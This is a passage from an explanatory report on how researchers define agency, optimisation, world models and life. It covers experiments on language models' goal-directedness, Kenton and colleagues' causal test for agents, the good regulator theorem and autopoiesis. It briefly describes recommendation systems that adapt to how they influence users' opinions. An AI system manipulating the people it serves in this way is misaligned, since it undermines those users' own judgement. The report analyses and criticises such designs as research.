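The towers were made of simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task was the same, except that a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The last task kept these disruptions and also hid the heights.

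To find out what a model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. For example, they asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so.

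A model's effort did not always match its ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose which tower to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

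Developers also train models to be brief and finish promptly, which could explain these results. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing brevity and speed very well. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. They also left out models trained to reason at length, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. All eight models tested are now old, and the experiment is more useful as a method than as a guide to current systems.

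### Which tools will work

A prompt that makes a model try harder both tests the model and influences it. Levin's version of the intentional stance is about influence, since he judges claims about a system's mind by which tools work on that system. He calls a system's openness to such tools its persuadability.

Systems can be ranked by how much you need to know about their insides to make a large and specific change in their behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, you have to alter its parts. A thermostat has a dial, so you can give it a new target without touching the wiring. A trainer can teach a dog with rewards while knowing nothing about its neurons, and you can sometimes change a person's plans with one good argument.

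A rock comes last on this scale because you can only push it or break it. You can lead a bacterium somewhere with a trail of sugar, but you can't easily give it a new target as you can with a thermostat.

Testing a claim of agency by intervening suits an engineer better than judging it by observation alone, and it gives the claim a chance to fail. If someone describes a tissue as having a goal and no signal will change what it builds, the description was not useful. But a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has found the right signal yet. A system may also respond to a tool because someone built it to, like a lamp that switches off at the word "off" but responds to almost no other language.

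### New situations

A description can predict well in every situation we have seen and fail in the next. Suppose that in every trial the cheese has been under a lamp. "The mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse goes to the lamp" fit those trials equally well, and we can't distinguish them by running more trials of the same kind, only by moving the lamp away from the cheese.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on jbkjr's essay. Arguments that an AI might cause a catastrophe are about what it will do in circumstances nobody has observed. If "agent" means a system that the intentional stance predicts well, then calling an AI an agent summarises the cases we have seen, but gives no reason to expect the AI to behave like an agent in a case that ends in human extinction.

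jbkjr replied that we can require the description to hold in new situations before we call something an agent. To find one that does, we would probably need to know something about how the system works, but that knowledge would support the description without changing what "agent" means. Shah agreed.

I think the reply rescues the definition, but at a price.

 

The definition originally relied only on a system's behaviour. Applying it with confidence now requires either testing the system in changed conditions or looking inside it, which other accounts of agency do from the start.

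MEG has the same weakness. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely happened to fit its behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Changes that left the task equally difficult did not disrupt the agent's pursuit of its goal, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected that pursuit. Watching the agent only in its original environment would not have revealed the effect of these cues.

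In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Chris Leong described a metal ball that someone steers with a hidden magnet. The intentional stance predicts the ball's behaviour very well. But the goal belongs to the person holding the magnet, so an engineer who copied the ball would not get an agent.

A good description of a system doesn't tell a builder how to make it. "It wants to win at Go" summarises AlphaGo far better than a list of its parameters does, but she would need the parameters to reproduce its play. Measures of goal-directedness do give her a target. Developers train many modern systems by adjusting them until a score improves, and both MacDermott and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues warn that someone could use their measures in this way to make a system more goal-directed. This might well work, but, as with Wade's beetles, the search could find any mechanism that raised the score, and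 the score would not show which one it had found.

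## Agency as a structure inside the system

A goal-directedness score depends only on behaviour, so two systems with the same score can work in different ways. Some researchers have instead tried to define agency by a system's internal organisation, or by what the system would do if someone changed its parts or its surroundings.

### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. He calls the larger set the basin of attraction.

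A ball in a bowl is a simple case. Wherever you place the ball, it rolls to the bottom, even if you push it on the way. But it can't recover from every disturbance. For example, if you swap the ball for a cube, the cube won't roll.

For a thermostat, the system includes the thermostat, the heater and the room. On a winter day, the room ends up between 19 and 21°C whether it starts at 5°C or 15°C, and it recovers after someone opens a window for a few minutes. A cut wire puts the system outside the basin, as does a heatwave if the thermostat controls only a heater.

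A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it keeps growing if you cut off a branch. Flint points out that even a tree cut at the base can grow a new trunk, and he thinks no man-made system recovers from damage on that scale.

*E. coli* in a dish with food at one end is a weak optimising system, since it tends to drift back towards the food if you move it away. A rock holds together, but it isn't an optimising system, because its pieces don't rejoin if you break it.

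The definition applies to software too. A program can find the square root of 2 by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error. If you change the guess to 1.8 partway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

Flint also asks how small a change would give the system a different target. You can change a thermostat's target by turning its dial, but to change the ball's you would need a differently shaped bowl. To make a tree grow leaves of another shape, you would have to change the genes in all its cells. This is close to Levin's persuadability, although Flint counts physical changes to the system as well as signals sent to it.

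Flint doesn't assume that an optimising system has one part that optimises and another that it acts on. A robot and the vase it moves can be divided this way, but a tree can't. He compares asking which part of the tree does the optimising to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He may be right about trees, but an engineer who wants to build an agent needs to know which part of the system to build.

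### The bottle cap

One natural definition is that a system optimises for an outcome if the outcome would be much worse without the system, or if the system acted randomly. Optimisation power fits this definition when it is measured against what would happen without steering. By this definition, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, because the water stays in much more reliably with the cap than without it.

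Filan argues in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that it is wrong to call a bottle cap an optimiser, because the cap is only a rigid object and its designer did the optimising. One possible reply is to call something an optimiser only if that is the simplest way to describe it, which excludes the cap.

Filan therefore offers his liver as a second example. A liver is too complicated to dismiss as a rigid object. Without his liver he would die and stop earning money, but it would be strange to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

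A later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes the opposite mistake. Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by the definition he would not be optimising for a win, although he plainly is. One reader replied that if Filan wanted only for his side to win, he was optimising imperfectly by not handing over to Shin.

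Flint's definition deals well with the cap. Water that gets out doesn't go back in, so there is no wider set of states from which the system returns to its target. In the liver case, the optimising system is the whole person in an economy, and the liver is just a part that this system needs.

Filan wanted a definition that an engineer could check from a program's source code without running it. He worried that a program engineers had selected for its good results might itself search for actions that score well on some measure, and that this measure might match the engineers' own only in the situations they tested. In a review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that met this need. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers looking for a formal definition of an optimising system, also reports that there is no accepted one.

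### What would change the mouse's mind

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent differently, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to make a profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

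The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because the floor is icy, it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

The causal graph has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. One arrow runs from the choice to the position and another from the position to the cheese. The graph would be the same if the mouse chose by tossing a coin, so it doesn't yet show whether the mouse is an agent.

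Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that determines it. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for the cheese is the chance that it is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can then change one mechanism and see whether the policy changes.

| Ice | Cheese | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
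|---|---|---|---|
| Lands where it chose 75% of the time | On the right 90% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Lands where it chose 75% of the time | On the right 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Lands where it chose 25% of the time | On the right 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left after either change. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the mechanism that changed to the mouse's policy. A mouse that chose by tossing a coin would have no such arrows, because neither change would affect its policy. These arrows run from the consequences of the choice back to the rule for making it, in the opposite direction to the ordinary ones.

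The experimenter could keep the new conditions in place for many trials and look at what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled. An unexpected change in a single trial would not be a fair test, because the mouse would have had no chance to learn about it.

Another experiment shows whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. Suppose the mouse is now equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting its policy to the ice, it valued its position only as a way of getting cheese. The algorithm uses experiments like this to label the choice as a decision and the cheese as what the mouse values.

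### The thermostat and its designers

For a thermostat, the same test would be to replace the heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the machine on when the temperature dropped below 19°C, making the room colder, and would never learn to do otherwise. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent.

But the designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known about the cooling machine, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, when a program learns by trial and error and then stops learning, the training process is an agent, though the finished policy generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues think this helps explain where simple agents get much of their goal-directedness.

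This answer is sensible, but it also applies to many other things. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps, so a bottle cap together with its manufacturer also passes the test. Similarly, if the chemicals that *E. coli* swims towards became poisonous, a single cell would probably keep swimming towards them, but natural selection might change its descendants. The result of the test therefore depends on how much of a system's history the experimenter includes.

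It also depends on which variables she includes. In the previous section, a person steered a metal ball with a hidden magnet. If the graph includes the person's hand, the test should identify the hand's movements as decisions. If the graph leaves out the hand, the algorithm will attribute the decision to the ball, because when a decision is missing from the graph, the algorithm labels whatever that decision directly affects as a decision.

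### What the algorithm assumes

The algorithm first finds the arrows between variables. For each pair, it holds all the other variables fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other changes. Kenton and colleagues prove that it then identifies the decisions and goals correctly, but only under strong assumptions.

The experimenter must be able to replace the rule behind any variable with any other fixed rule. Agents must respond optimally to every change and always choose between equally good policies in the same way. No real mouse does this, so a real experiment could miss an agent that is slow to learn.

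The algorithm also assumes that only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences, and that each agent's decisions and goals form a separate connected group. If a person and a robot helper share a goal, the second assumption fails and the algorithm counts them as one agent. If one agent's choice affects only another agent's reward, the algorithm can miss the first agent.

Thinking through experiments can expose a mistake in a design, even without running them all. Some researchers had proposed that a recommendation system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's real clicks. They hoped the system would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people started reacting differently to recommendations. If engineers had built the user model from records of past clicks, as they commonly do,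 its predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would therefore be adapting to the way it influences people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the definition into a scale based on how a system generates actions, represents their outcomes, and adapts when those outcomes change. A thermostat fails because it can't adapt. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grip after dropping something does better. A large language model also gets some credit, because it adapts to its current conversation even though its parameters stay fixed. But Miehling and colleagues think language models learn only correlations between prompts and responses, and don't model the effects of actions. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether they are right, unless some kinds of success are impossible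 without such a model.

### The good regulator theorem

A *world model* is information inside a system from which someone could predict the effects of the system's actions. Researchers also use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to various things, including video generators and learned simulators, and calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous.

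In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made the best-known claim that success requires a model. They argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. On this view, a good thermostat would have to be a model of the room.

The theorem they proved is much weaker, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains. In the theorem, a good regulator is one that makes the result as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator can detect whether the day is cold or mild. If it tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat the room, the temperature will vary more than it needs to. It would do at least as well to choose one response to cold days and stick to it.

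Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that the best regulator responds to each condition in a fixed way. They counted this fixed set of responses as a model. But the response can be the same in every condition, so if doing nothing keeps a room's temperature steadiest, a rock counts as a model of the room. A regulator that reliably keeps the room at 50°C also counts as good, because the theorem's criterion is how predictable the result is, regardless of whether anyone wants it.

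### Why many tasks need more than one

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a fix in 2021. His regulator receives incomplete information about the system and has to store a summary of it. It then learns which task it has to do, and has to act using the summary.

Suppose the regulator has received a weather report and must later decide whether to thaw a pipe. Thawing the pipe is worth 1 if the pipe is frozen and nothing if it isn't, and the regulator doesn't yet know what thawing will cost. The best policy is to thaw whenever the probability that the pipe is frozen exceeds the cost. If the cost might turn out to be 0.35, the regulator's summary of the report has to distinguish a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.4. If the cost could be any number between 0 and 1, the summary has to contain the exact probability.

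If the later tasks are varied enough, the summary must contain everything the regulator could work out about how likely each state of the system is. This is a model in a much more useful sense than Conant and Ashby's. A regulator with only one task, such as a thermostat, needs far less information.

In their 2025 theorem for embodied agents, Virgo and colleagues kept the single task but weakened the conclusion. They showed that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulating something as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives new inputs. For a working thermostat, we could interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is below 21°C, and "heater off" as the belief that it is above 19°C.

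The theorem covers far more systems than Conant and Ashby's theorem, but the model may be trivial. For example, a rock's single state can stand for the belief that anything might be happening. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer's interpretation, as in Biehl and Virgo's earlier work, so an engineer shouldn't expect to find it as a part inside the machine.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

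Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result by requiring more of the agent, which must do reasonably well at every goal in a large set, including goals with several steps.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows the current one. The chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. Goals include reaching a state immediately or eventually, completing a sequence of such steps, and completing either one sequence or another. The *depth* of a goal, n, is its number of steps.

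The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how the agent works or was trained, and they don't require it to have consistent beliefs or preferences.

To recover the model, the experimenter offers the agent choices between two goals that it can't both achieve. In a simplified example, a door opens with probability 0.7 when the agent presses a button. We don't know this number, but we want to find out whether the agent's behaviour depends on it. We ask the agent to commit to predicting either that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times, and then to press the button ten times.

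If k is 6, the chance of "at most 6" is about 35%, so a perfect agent picks "more than 6". If k is 7, the chance of "at most 7" is about 62%, so it picks "at most 7". Because the agent's answer changes between 6 and 7, we can infer that the door opens about seven times out of ten. We can do the same for every state and action without looking inside the agent, and the results make up a model of the environment.

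For a real probability P and a recovered estimate P̂, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, P is 0.7. If the agent always performs as well as possible on goals with 11 steps, the estimate of P is within about 0.2 of the true value. With 1,001 steps, it is within about 0.02. Even if the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as it could on these longer goals, the estimate is within about 0.04. An agent that can do anything useful over such long sequences has to be sensitive to how its environment works.

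The method is less reliable for rare events. If the door opens only once in a thousand presses, the error for a perfect agent at 1,001 steps can be as large as 0.0014, which is more than the 0.001 probability being estimated. It may then be impossible to tell from the agent's choices whether the door can open at all. Someone worried about rare disasters can't rely on this method to show that an agent knows about them.

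The guarantee also doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. So the theorem doesn't imply that a thermostat or a bacterium has a world model, because neither can accept varied goals with many steps.

The method was tested on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, but the environment was very small.

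The original theorem also requires the agent to see the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that even agents less general than the original theorem requires contain enough information to compute a model of their environment.

Passing Richens and colleagues' test doesn't make something an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. A program that no longer learns could achieve many goals in an unchanging environment, but fail to adapt if its actions began to have different effects. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that a system able to adapt to enough changes of that kind must have learned a causal model, a model of what causes what. Adapting to such changes requires knowing more about the environment than achieving many goals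 does.

### A very large table

The theorem shows that the information in a world model is present in the agent's policy, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan. Their method would work equally well on an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history. The table would contain a world model in their sense, but it would just look up answers.

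Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, asked in 2019 whether anything that behaves like an agent must be built like one. Being built like an agent might mean having a world model, a representation of a goal, and a process that uses the model to choose actions that serve the goal. The table seems to show that the answer is no.

Garrabrant didn't think the table settled the matter, because somebody has to produce it. A table filled in at random would almost never behave like an agent, and the only practical way to find one that does may be to use an agent. He suggested that agent-like organisation must exist in the program, in its history, or in whatever process drew our attention to it. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat and its designers.

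A more direct objection to the table is its size. If a system receives one yes-or-no input per turn, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible histories after 300 turns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that responds well to all these histories has to calculate its responses using something more compact than a table.

Alex Altair has tried to make this into a precise conjecture, roughly that any policy that does well in a wide range of environments and has a short enough description must be organised approximately like an agent. The conjecture has to require high performance, because some very short rules do fairly well without planning. For example, the policy described earlier in this report repeats whatever has just earned a reward and switches when it gets nothing.

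Limits on training also help to rule out the table. Suppose a game has 10²⁰ positions and a program has trained on a billion of them. Even if it memorised all of them, it would know only one position in every hundred billion. If it plays well from positions picked at random, it must be doing something other than remembering. But it might be using a large collection of rules of thumb, which isn't the organisation Garrabrant had in mind.

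The results proved so far concern what information a successful system must carry. Researchers would need an accepted definition of agent-like organisation before they could prove that such a system must have it, and they don't yet agree even on what counts as an optimising system.

Engineers can also look inside particular systems. They often train a second program, called a probe, to read some fact about the world, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game, from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network acts as though the board had changed. If it does, they have evidence that the network uses the information. Richens and colleagues' method can't provide this evidence. However, engineers usually have to decide in advance what to look for, and Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in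 the network, in the probe, or in the two together.

### Memory and adaptation

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler approach, which is to look at how a system turns inputs into outputs and whether the way it does this changes.

Their Class I systems respond only to the present input and have no memory. Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs affect the response, but the rule for combining them stays fixed. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done. With I for the input, R for the response and T for the rule, and leaving out random noise, a Class III system follows two equations:

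R_t = T_t(I_t)

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

G is the method the system uses to revise its rule after each response. Kagan and colleagues argue that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent.

They illustrate the difference with simulated memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. Plotting a memristor's output against a repeating input produces a loop, which is a sign of memory. An ordinary memristor retraces the same loop on every cycle, so it belongs to Class II. When they add a slow feedback process that adjusts the strength of the input, the loop drifts from one cycle to the next, which shows that the component is adapting.

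An engineer could run this test on a circuit or a culture of living neurons without guessing at the system's goals. A rock would fail it. *E. coli* would probably pass, since it gradually adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors to the background level of a chemical. But the adapting memristor also passes, even though it isn't trying to do anything. Kenton and colleagues also require an agent to adapt for the sake of an outcome.

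Kagan and colleagues are less convincing about thermostats. They place on/off thermostats in Class I, where it should be possible to work out the input from the output. But the output is "heater on" at both 12°C and 15°C. A thermostat that switches on below 19°C and off above 21°C also needs to remember its last setting, which should put it in Class II. The thermostat in their simulation switches on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it can't regulate temperature.

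The line between Class II and Class III is also hard to draw. If we count the changing rule T as part of the system's internal state, the system has a larger memory and a single fixed procedure for updating it, which is how Kagan and colleagues define Class II. They put recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, in Class III. But once training ends, such a network's parameters normally stay fixed and only its internal state changes, so by their definition it could equally belong in Class II.

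## Aliveness as self-maintenance and reproduction

A bacterium finds its own energy, replaces its worn-out molecules and divides in two. Even a memristor that adapts needs someone to supply its current, and a neural network doesn't repair the computer it runs on. Defining precisely what the bacterium does would give us a test for life that doesn't depend on appearance, and might also explain where goals come from.

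### NASA's definition, clause by clause

The best-known definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". In *Life doesn't have to be biological*, the physicist Sara Walker traces it to a working group that John Rummel organised while he managed NASA's Exobiology Program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* credits the wording to the chemist Gerald Joyce and treats the definition as operational, meaning that it helps people decide what to look for without settling every odd case.

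Darwinian evolution requires a population whose members vary, pass on their variations and compete for limited resources. Bacteria meet these conditions, while rocks and thermostats don't. Four other cases are less clear.

| | Self-sustaining? | Chemical? | Capable of Darwinian evolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Virus | Depends on the reading | Yes | Yes |
| Flame | While there is fuel | Yes | No |
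| Self-copying program | No, people run the computer | No | Yes, if copies vary and compete |

Mules are nearly always sterile, so the definition seems to imply that they aren't alive. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, defends the definition against this "mule's problem". One defense is that no individual horse evolves either. *The essence of life* argues that only lineages evolve, so the definition conflates lineages with individuals and should be split. Under a separate definition for individuals, a mule could count as alive because of how its body works, whether or not it has foals.

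The virus is a harder case because people disagree about what "self-sustaining" means. All living things need food, so the term has to allow for that. In *Q&A*, a supporter of the definition explains that the panel meant only that life must not need an intelligent keeper to feed it. A flu virus qualifies by that standard, since it reaches its next host without anyone's help. Joyce's stricter reading in *Bit by Bit* is that all the information the system needs to evolve must be part of the evolving system. A virus doesn't qualify on this reading, because it relies on its host's genes for much of the machinery that copies it.

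A related reason for excluding viruses, given in *Viruses in astrobiology*, is that they can't use outside matter and energy to build internal order as cells do. Other scientists think having a genome, reproducing and evolving is enough for viruses to count as alive.

Joyce's laboratory made a system that gets the opposite verdicts. It uses pairs of RNA enzymes, each of which builds the other by joining two shorter pieces of RNA. The pieces come in thousands of versions, so millions of combinations are possible, and the ones that copy themselves fastest take over until better ones appear. Joyce counts this as self-sustained evolution outside biology. But a chemist has to supply the pieces, so by the panel's reading the system does not sustain itself.

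A flame takes in fuel and oxygen and spreads, but it doesn't pass on traits. Given the same fuel, a fire started by a candle burns just like one started by lightning, so natural selection has no inherited differences to act on.

A self-copying program fails the "chemical" clause whatever else it does. *Q&A* explains that the definers included the clause because they don't believe any other kind of life could exist, and that they would change the definition at once if they met talking beings made of pure energy. The clause makes sense for a space agency, which has to decide what its instruments should detect. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* notes that the wording directs the search towards chemical networks that support evolution. For someone trying to build life in software, the clause rules out success from the start.

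The definition is also easier for builders to meet because it depends only on what a system can do. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* mentions a proposal that life must also have an evolutionary past. Under that proposal, a perfect copy of *E. coli* assembled from bottled chemicals would not be alive, although no test on the copy could distinguish it from the original.

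### What 68 experts said

Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025), in *What Lives?*, asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and engineering to define life in about three sentences. They chose people whose papers bear on the question and analysed 68 answers, including two of their own, from 14 countries. *Biological Theory* published the study in 2026.

They first sorted the answers by hand, allowing each to go into several categories. About 30% mentioned self-organisation or other dynamics, and 26% mentioned energy or thermodynamics. Autonomy, agency or goals came up in 17 answers, while replication, evolution or heredity came up in only 14, even though evolution is central to NASA's definition. Of all the answers, 54% treated life as a matter of degree.

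They then had three language models score every pair of definitions from −1 (incompatible) to 1 (fully aligned). Each model scored each pair three times in each order, and the final score is the average of all 18 judgements. A program started with every definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups until another merger would have joined clearly different ideas.

This left eight groups. The two largest, with 24 and 21 members, contain 66% of the definitions. One emphasises goals and information processing and the other emphasises energy flow, but a model's summaries of both describe a system that maintains itself inside a boundary. The average score was 0.51 for definitions in the same group, which means substantial overlap on the scale the models used, and 0.15 for definitions in different groups, which means slight overlap.

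The groups depend partly on which model sorts the definitions. On its own, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found seven groups and Llama 3.3 found eleven, and all three models agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 54% of pairs. Llama put 32 of the 68 people into a single group, according to the supplement that Bender and colleagues published with the journal version. A more important limitation is that nobody asked the experts to classify a virus or a flame. Two definitions can sound alike but lead to different classifications, as the two readings of "self-sustaining" show.

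Some of the answers differed sharply. Chris Adami defined life as "information that can replicate itself", which someone could check in a program or a test tube. For Chris Fields, "to be alive is to be considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive". This defines life as a percept, so a builder could check only people's reactions. Many of the respondents then argued by e-mail, and *Defining Life* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the exchange almost word for word.

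### A cell that makes its own wall

Self-maintenance inside a boundary is called *autopoiesis*. Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a definition in 1974 that doesn't mention reproduction. A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes producing components that keep regenerating the network and form a boundary that makes it a distinct unit in space.

By this definition a mule is alive, but a virus particle, a thermostat and a rock are not. Virus particles and rocks make nothing, and a thermostat doesn't make its own sensor or casing. Varela, Maturana and Uribe thought reproduction was secondary because something has to exist as a unit before it can be copied.

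They also simulated a minimal example on a grid, with three kinds of particle called substrate, catalyst and link. The grid starts out mostly full of substrate, with one catalyst, and the particles move at random.

1. When two substrate particles are next to the catalyst, they can combine into a link.
2. Links can bond to each other, each to at most two others, and so form chains.
3. A chain sometimes closes into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring, but links and the catalyst can't.
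4. Substrate keeps drifting in, so the catalyst keeps making links, which are now trapped inside.
5. Any link can fall apart into two substrate particles. When this opens a hole in the ring, a loose link may drift into the gap and bond there.

The process that makes the links works only because the ring holds it together, and the ring also keeps the links close enough to repair holes in it. If no link reaches a hole in time, the contents escape and the cell ceases to exist.

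Nothing in the simulated cell makes the catalyst, so the cell would die if the catalyst broke down as the links do. In 1997, Varela and Barry McMullin also found that the original program had a rule missing from the published description, which stopped loose links near the wall from bonding too early. Without that rule, the links inside the cell bond with one another and are no longer free to plug holes, so an engineer could not have built even this toy cell from the published description alone.

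### A glider in the Game of Life

Different people could still apply the words "network", "produce" and "boundary" differently. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) describes how the cognitive scientist Randall Beer made some features of autopoiesis mathematically exact, starting in 2004 with a pattern called a glider.

Gliders occur in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Otherwise the cell is off in the next generation. Here is a glider at the start, after one generation and after four:

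```
Start        After 1      After 4

. O . .      . . . .      . . . .
. . O .      O . O .      . . O .
O O O .      . O O .      . . . O
. . . .      . O . .      . O O O
```

In every generation, two of the glider's five cells switch off and two others switch on. After four generations the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right. After eight, none of the original cells is still on, but the glider persists, much as a body outlasts most of its molecules.

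Beer treated each application of the rule to a cell as a process, and the cell's resulting state as what that process produces. The processes depend on one another because each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The off cells around the glider serve as its boundary, and they matter because switching one on can change what happens next. Anyone can therefore check whether a glider's network of processes keeps producing itself, without judging whether the glider looks alive.

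We can also say exactly what it means for a glider to die. If we switch off the single cell in the top row of the starting shape, the remaining four turn into a ring of six cells within three generations, and the ring never moves again. Beer sorted the possible disturbances of a glider into those it survives and those that destroy it. He treated the surviving glider's different reactions as everything it could know about its surroundings.

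To get this precision, he had to leave out matter and energy. Switching a cell on uses nothing up, so a glider has no metabolism and can't starve. Baltieri and colleagues warn that such abstraction may discard properties that a general theory needs. The grid's rules also account for much of a pattern's persistence. A square block of four cells stays on forever because each cell has the other three as neighbours. By the same kind of analysis, the block continually produces itself, although it is otherwise as inert as a rock. A glider shows that self-production can be defined exactly, but fitting the definition may not be enough to make something worth calling alive.

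### How much a system's knowledge helps it survive

In 2018, David Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky asked how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it keep existing, rather than how the system produces itself.

They needed a number for staying in existence, which they called *viability*. A living body can be in only a small share of the arrangements open to its molecules, and after death the molecules gradually spread out over many more. So they used minus the entropy of the system's state:

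viability = −H = Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x, and the entropy H is the average number of bits needed to specify the system's state. Viability is highest, at zero, when the system is certain to be in one state.

A thought experiment then scrambles the information the system has about its surroundings, making their states independent without changing the probabilities of each one's own states. If the system's viability is later lower than it would have been without the scrambling, the system needed some of that information. The part it needed is called *semantic information*.

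Suppose an animal remembers which of four places has food today and has time to visit only one. Each place is equally likely to have it, so the animal's memory holds two bits of information about the world. For simplicity, suppose also that a fed animal always ends up in the same state, while a starved one is equally likely to end up in any of 1,024 states.

With its memory intact, the animal always eats, so its entropy is 0. After scrambling, it still visits each place equally often, but it finds the food only a quarter of the time. It takes 0.81 bits on average to say whether it lived or died, and another 10 in the three-quarters of cases where it died:

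H = 0.81 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.31 bits

Two bits of memory therefore raised viability by 8.31 bits. If the animal also remembers whether a distant hill is in cloud, it has three bits of information about the world, but scrambling the third doesn't affect its viability, so only two are semantic. If it has time to visit two places, it only needs to know which pair contains the food, which takes one bit.

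Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish information the system has at the start, as in this example, from information it picks up later. *E. coli* relies mostly on the second kind. If its receptors stopped tracking the food around it, it might starve. In a broth that is equally rich everywhere, the same failure would do it no harm, so how much semantic information the cell has depends on where it lives.

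A rock persists very well, but scrambling its correlations with its environment wouldn't affect how long it lasts, so its semantic information is zero. A thermostat's is about zero too. If its reading were unrelated to the room's temperature, the residents would be uncomfortable, but the thermostat would remain intact. If we treated the whole house as the system and its pipes could freeze, the semantic information would no longer be close to zero.

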